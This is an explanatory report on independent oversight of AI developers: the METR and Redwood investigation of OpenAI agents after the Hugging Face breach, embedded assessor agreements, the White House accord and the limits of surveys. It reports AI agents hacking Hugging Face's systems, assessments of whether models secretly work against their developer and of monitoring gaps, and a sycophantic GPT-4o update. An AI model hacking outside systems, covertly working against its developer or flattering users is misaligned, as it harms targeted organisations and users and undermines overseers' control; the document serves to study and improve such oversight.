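After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how its agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI first planned for two days on its premises. It then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all, so that it could answer their questions about how it had assembled the data and give them a fuller set of transcripts. The investigators had to notice that records were missing before they could ask for them.

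OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation left out the training incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) compares the 91-page outside report with OpenAI's 37-page report, which covers the period before the attack and the days after it. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

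The outside report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of why the warnings in May and June failed to stop the evaluations.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls.

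The amount of material also limited the investigators, who had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). More days on site would have helped only if people had spent them checking more of that output.

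METR has since urged developers to track such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR also said these researchers should be able to run the models and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

In October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring but had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times.

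### Embedded assessors

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this with "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic may redact a few kinds of information, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

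METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but can also publish without approval. In the lowest tier, groups such as SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners also answer to a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Six people can still find serious faults in the areas they have time to examine, but a lack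 of findings about other areas is little evidence that those areas are free of faults.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's arrangement. A dash means the cited accounts give no length.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | — | No prior approval; limited redactions |
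| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against the company and whether it would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, records of the run and monitoring records | — | After redaction of confidential information |
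| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | Six weeks | No public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | How models work internally, to find and correct faults in training | "Deep access" to models and systems | — | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This may deter employees from reporting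 that a manager ignored a test result.

Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had dismissed him and two other safety employees, so he has reason to be critical, but he also knows first-hand how such access works. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, makes similar criticisms.

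OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI also cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful, even if the access is narrower than an employee's.

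The larger gap is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor could find that a monitor works well without learning whether anyone acts on its alerts. The closest planned work is a second assessment by Transluce in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect release decisions.

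### The White House accord

OpenAI says the November assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this voluntary agreement on 29 September. The agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's (2026) summary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

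Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, and works to prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks whether these controls work and makes sure any problems get fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from both the internal team and the outside reviewer, and is responsible for making sure the company corrects the faults.

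This gives findings a route to people with authority, which the May warning at OpenAI lacked. But the accord names no common auditor or test method, so each company can choose a reviewer and scope that suit it. As Business Standard describes them, the four layers also include neither a named person who accepts the remaining risk nor a result that must stop a release. A company could therefore satisfy the accord with assessments as narrow as OpenAI's.

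### Questionnaires and ratings

Sincere survey answers can be far from measured results, as Anthropic's employees show. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's strongest internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that the company as a whole was progressing at about twice its earlier rate. The two figures measure different things, since faster individual work does not speed up a company by the same amount. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

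Companies' formal answers can be accurate and still reveal little about their decisions. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, published by the OECD on 15 April 2025, OpenAI said that evaluations inform "deployment gating decisions" and that important findings from live use can lead to changes in its models. It answered yes when asked whether it used incident reports. These answers describe the whole loop from test to release to incident and back, but they do not identify who decides or give an example of a finding that stopped a release.

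Nine days later, OpenAI began rolling out the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had tested the update, so the answers were not false, but they did not show that users' approval in a trial could outweigh testers' doubts.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), part of a comparison of developers' safety practices, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received both early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates before release. The UK institute's later difficulty with GPT-5.5 doesn't contradict this, since it concerned a different model, but it does show that an answer given one year can't be assumed to hold the next.

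Another weakness of ratings based on published information is that they measure what a company discloses, which may differ from what it does. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a scoring sheet from December 2025, gave OpenAI a point for naming the software it uses to collect web pages and explaining how website owners can opt out. It gave no point on public training datasets because OpenAI had not disclosed its main sources. This is a fair way to measure openness, but a rating of safety practice that worked the same way could give a point to a company that published an incident plan its staff never used, and none to a company that rehearsed its plan well but kept it private.

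A survey's response rate matters too. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies answer a survey and 160 of them, or 80%, say they have an incident plan. Companies without a plan have more reason to ignore the questionnaire. If only 40% of the other 800 have a plan, the share across all 1,000 companies is 48%.

The wording of a question also affects what a survey can reveal. In March, the pharmacy chain could truthfully have said that a named person approved every release. If asked for the last release it had refused, it could have cited D-31, which is better evidence that its gate worked. Neither answer would have revealed that an engineer could change the symptom list without approval. A reviewer could have discovered this by testing whether the deployment software accepted an unapproved configuration.
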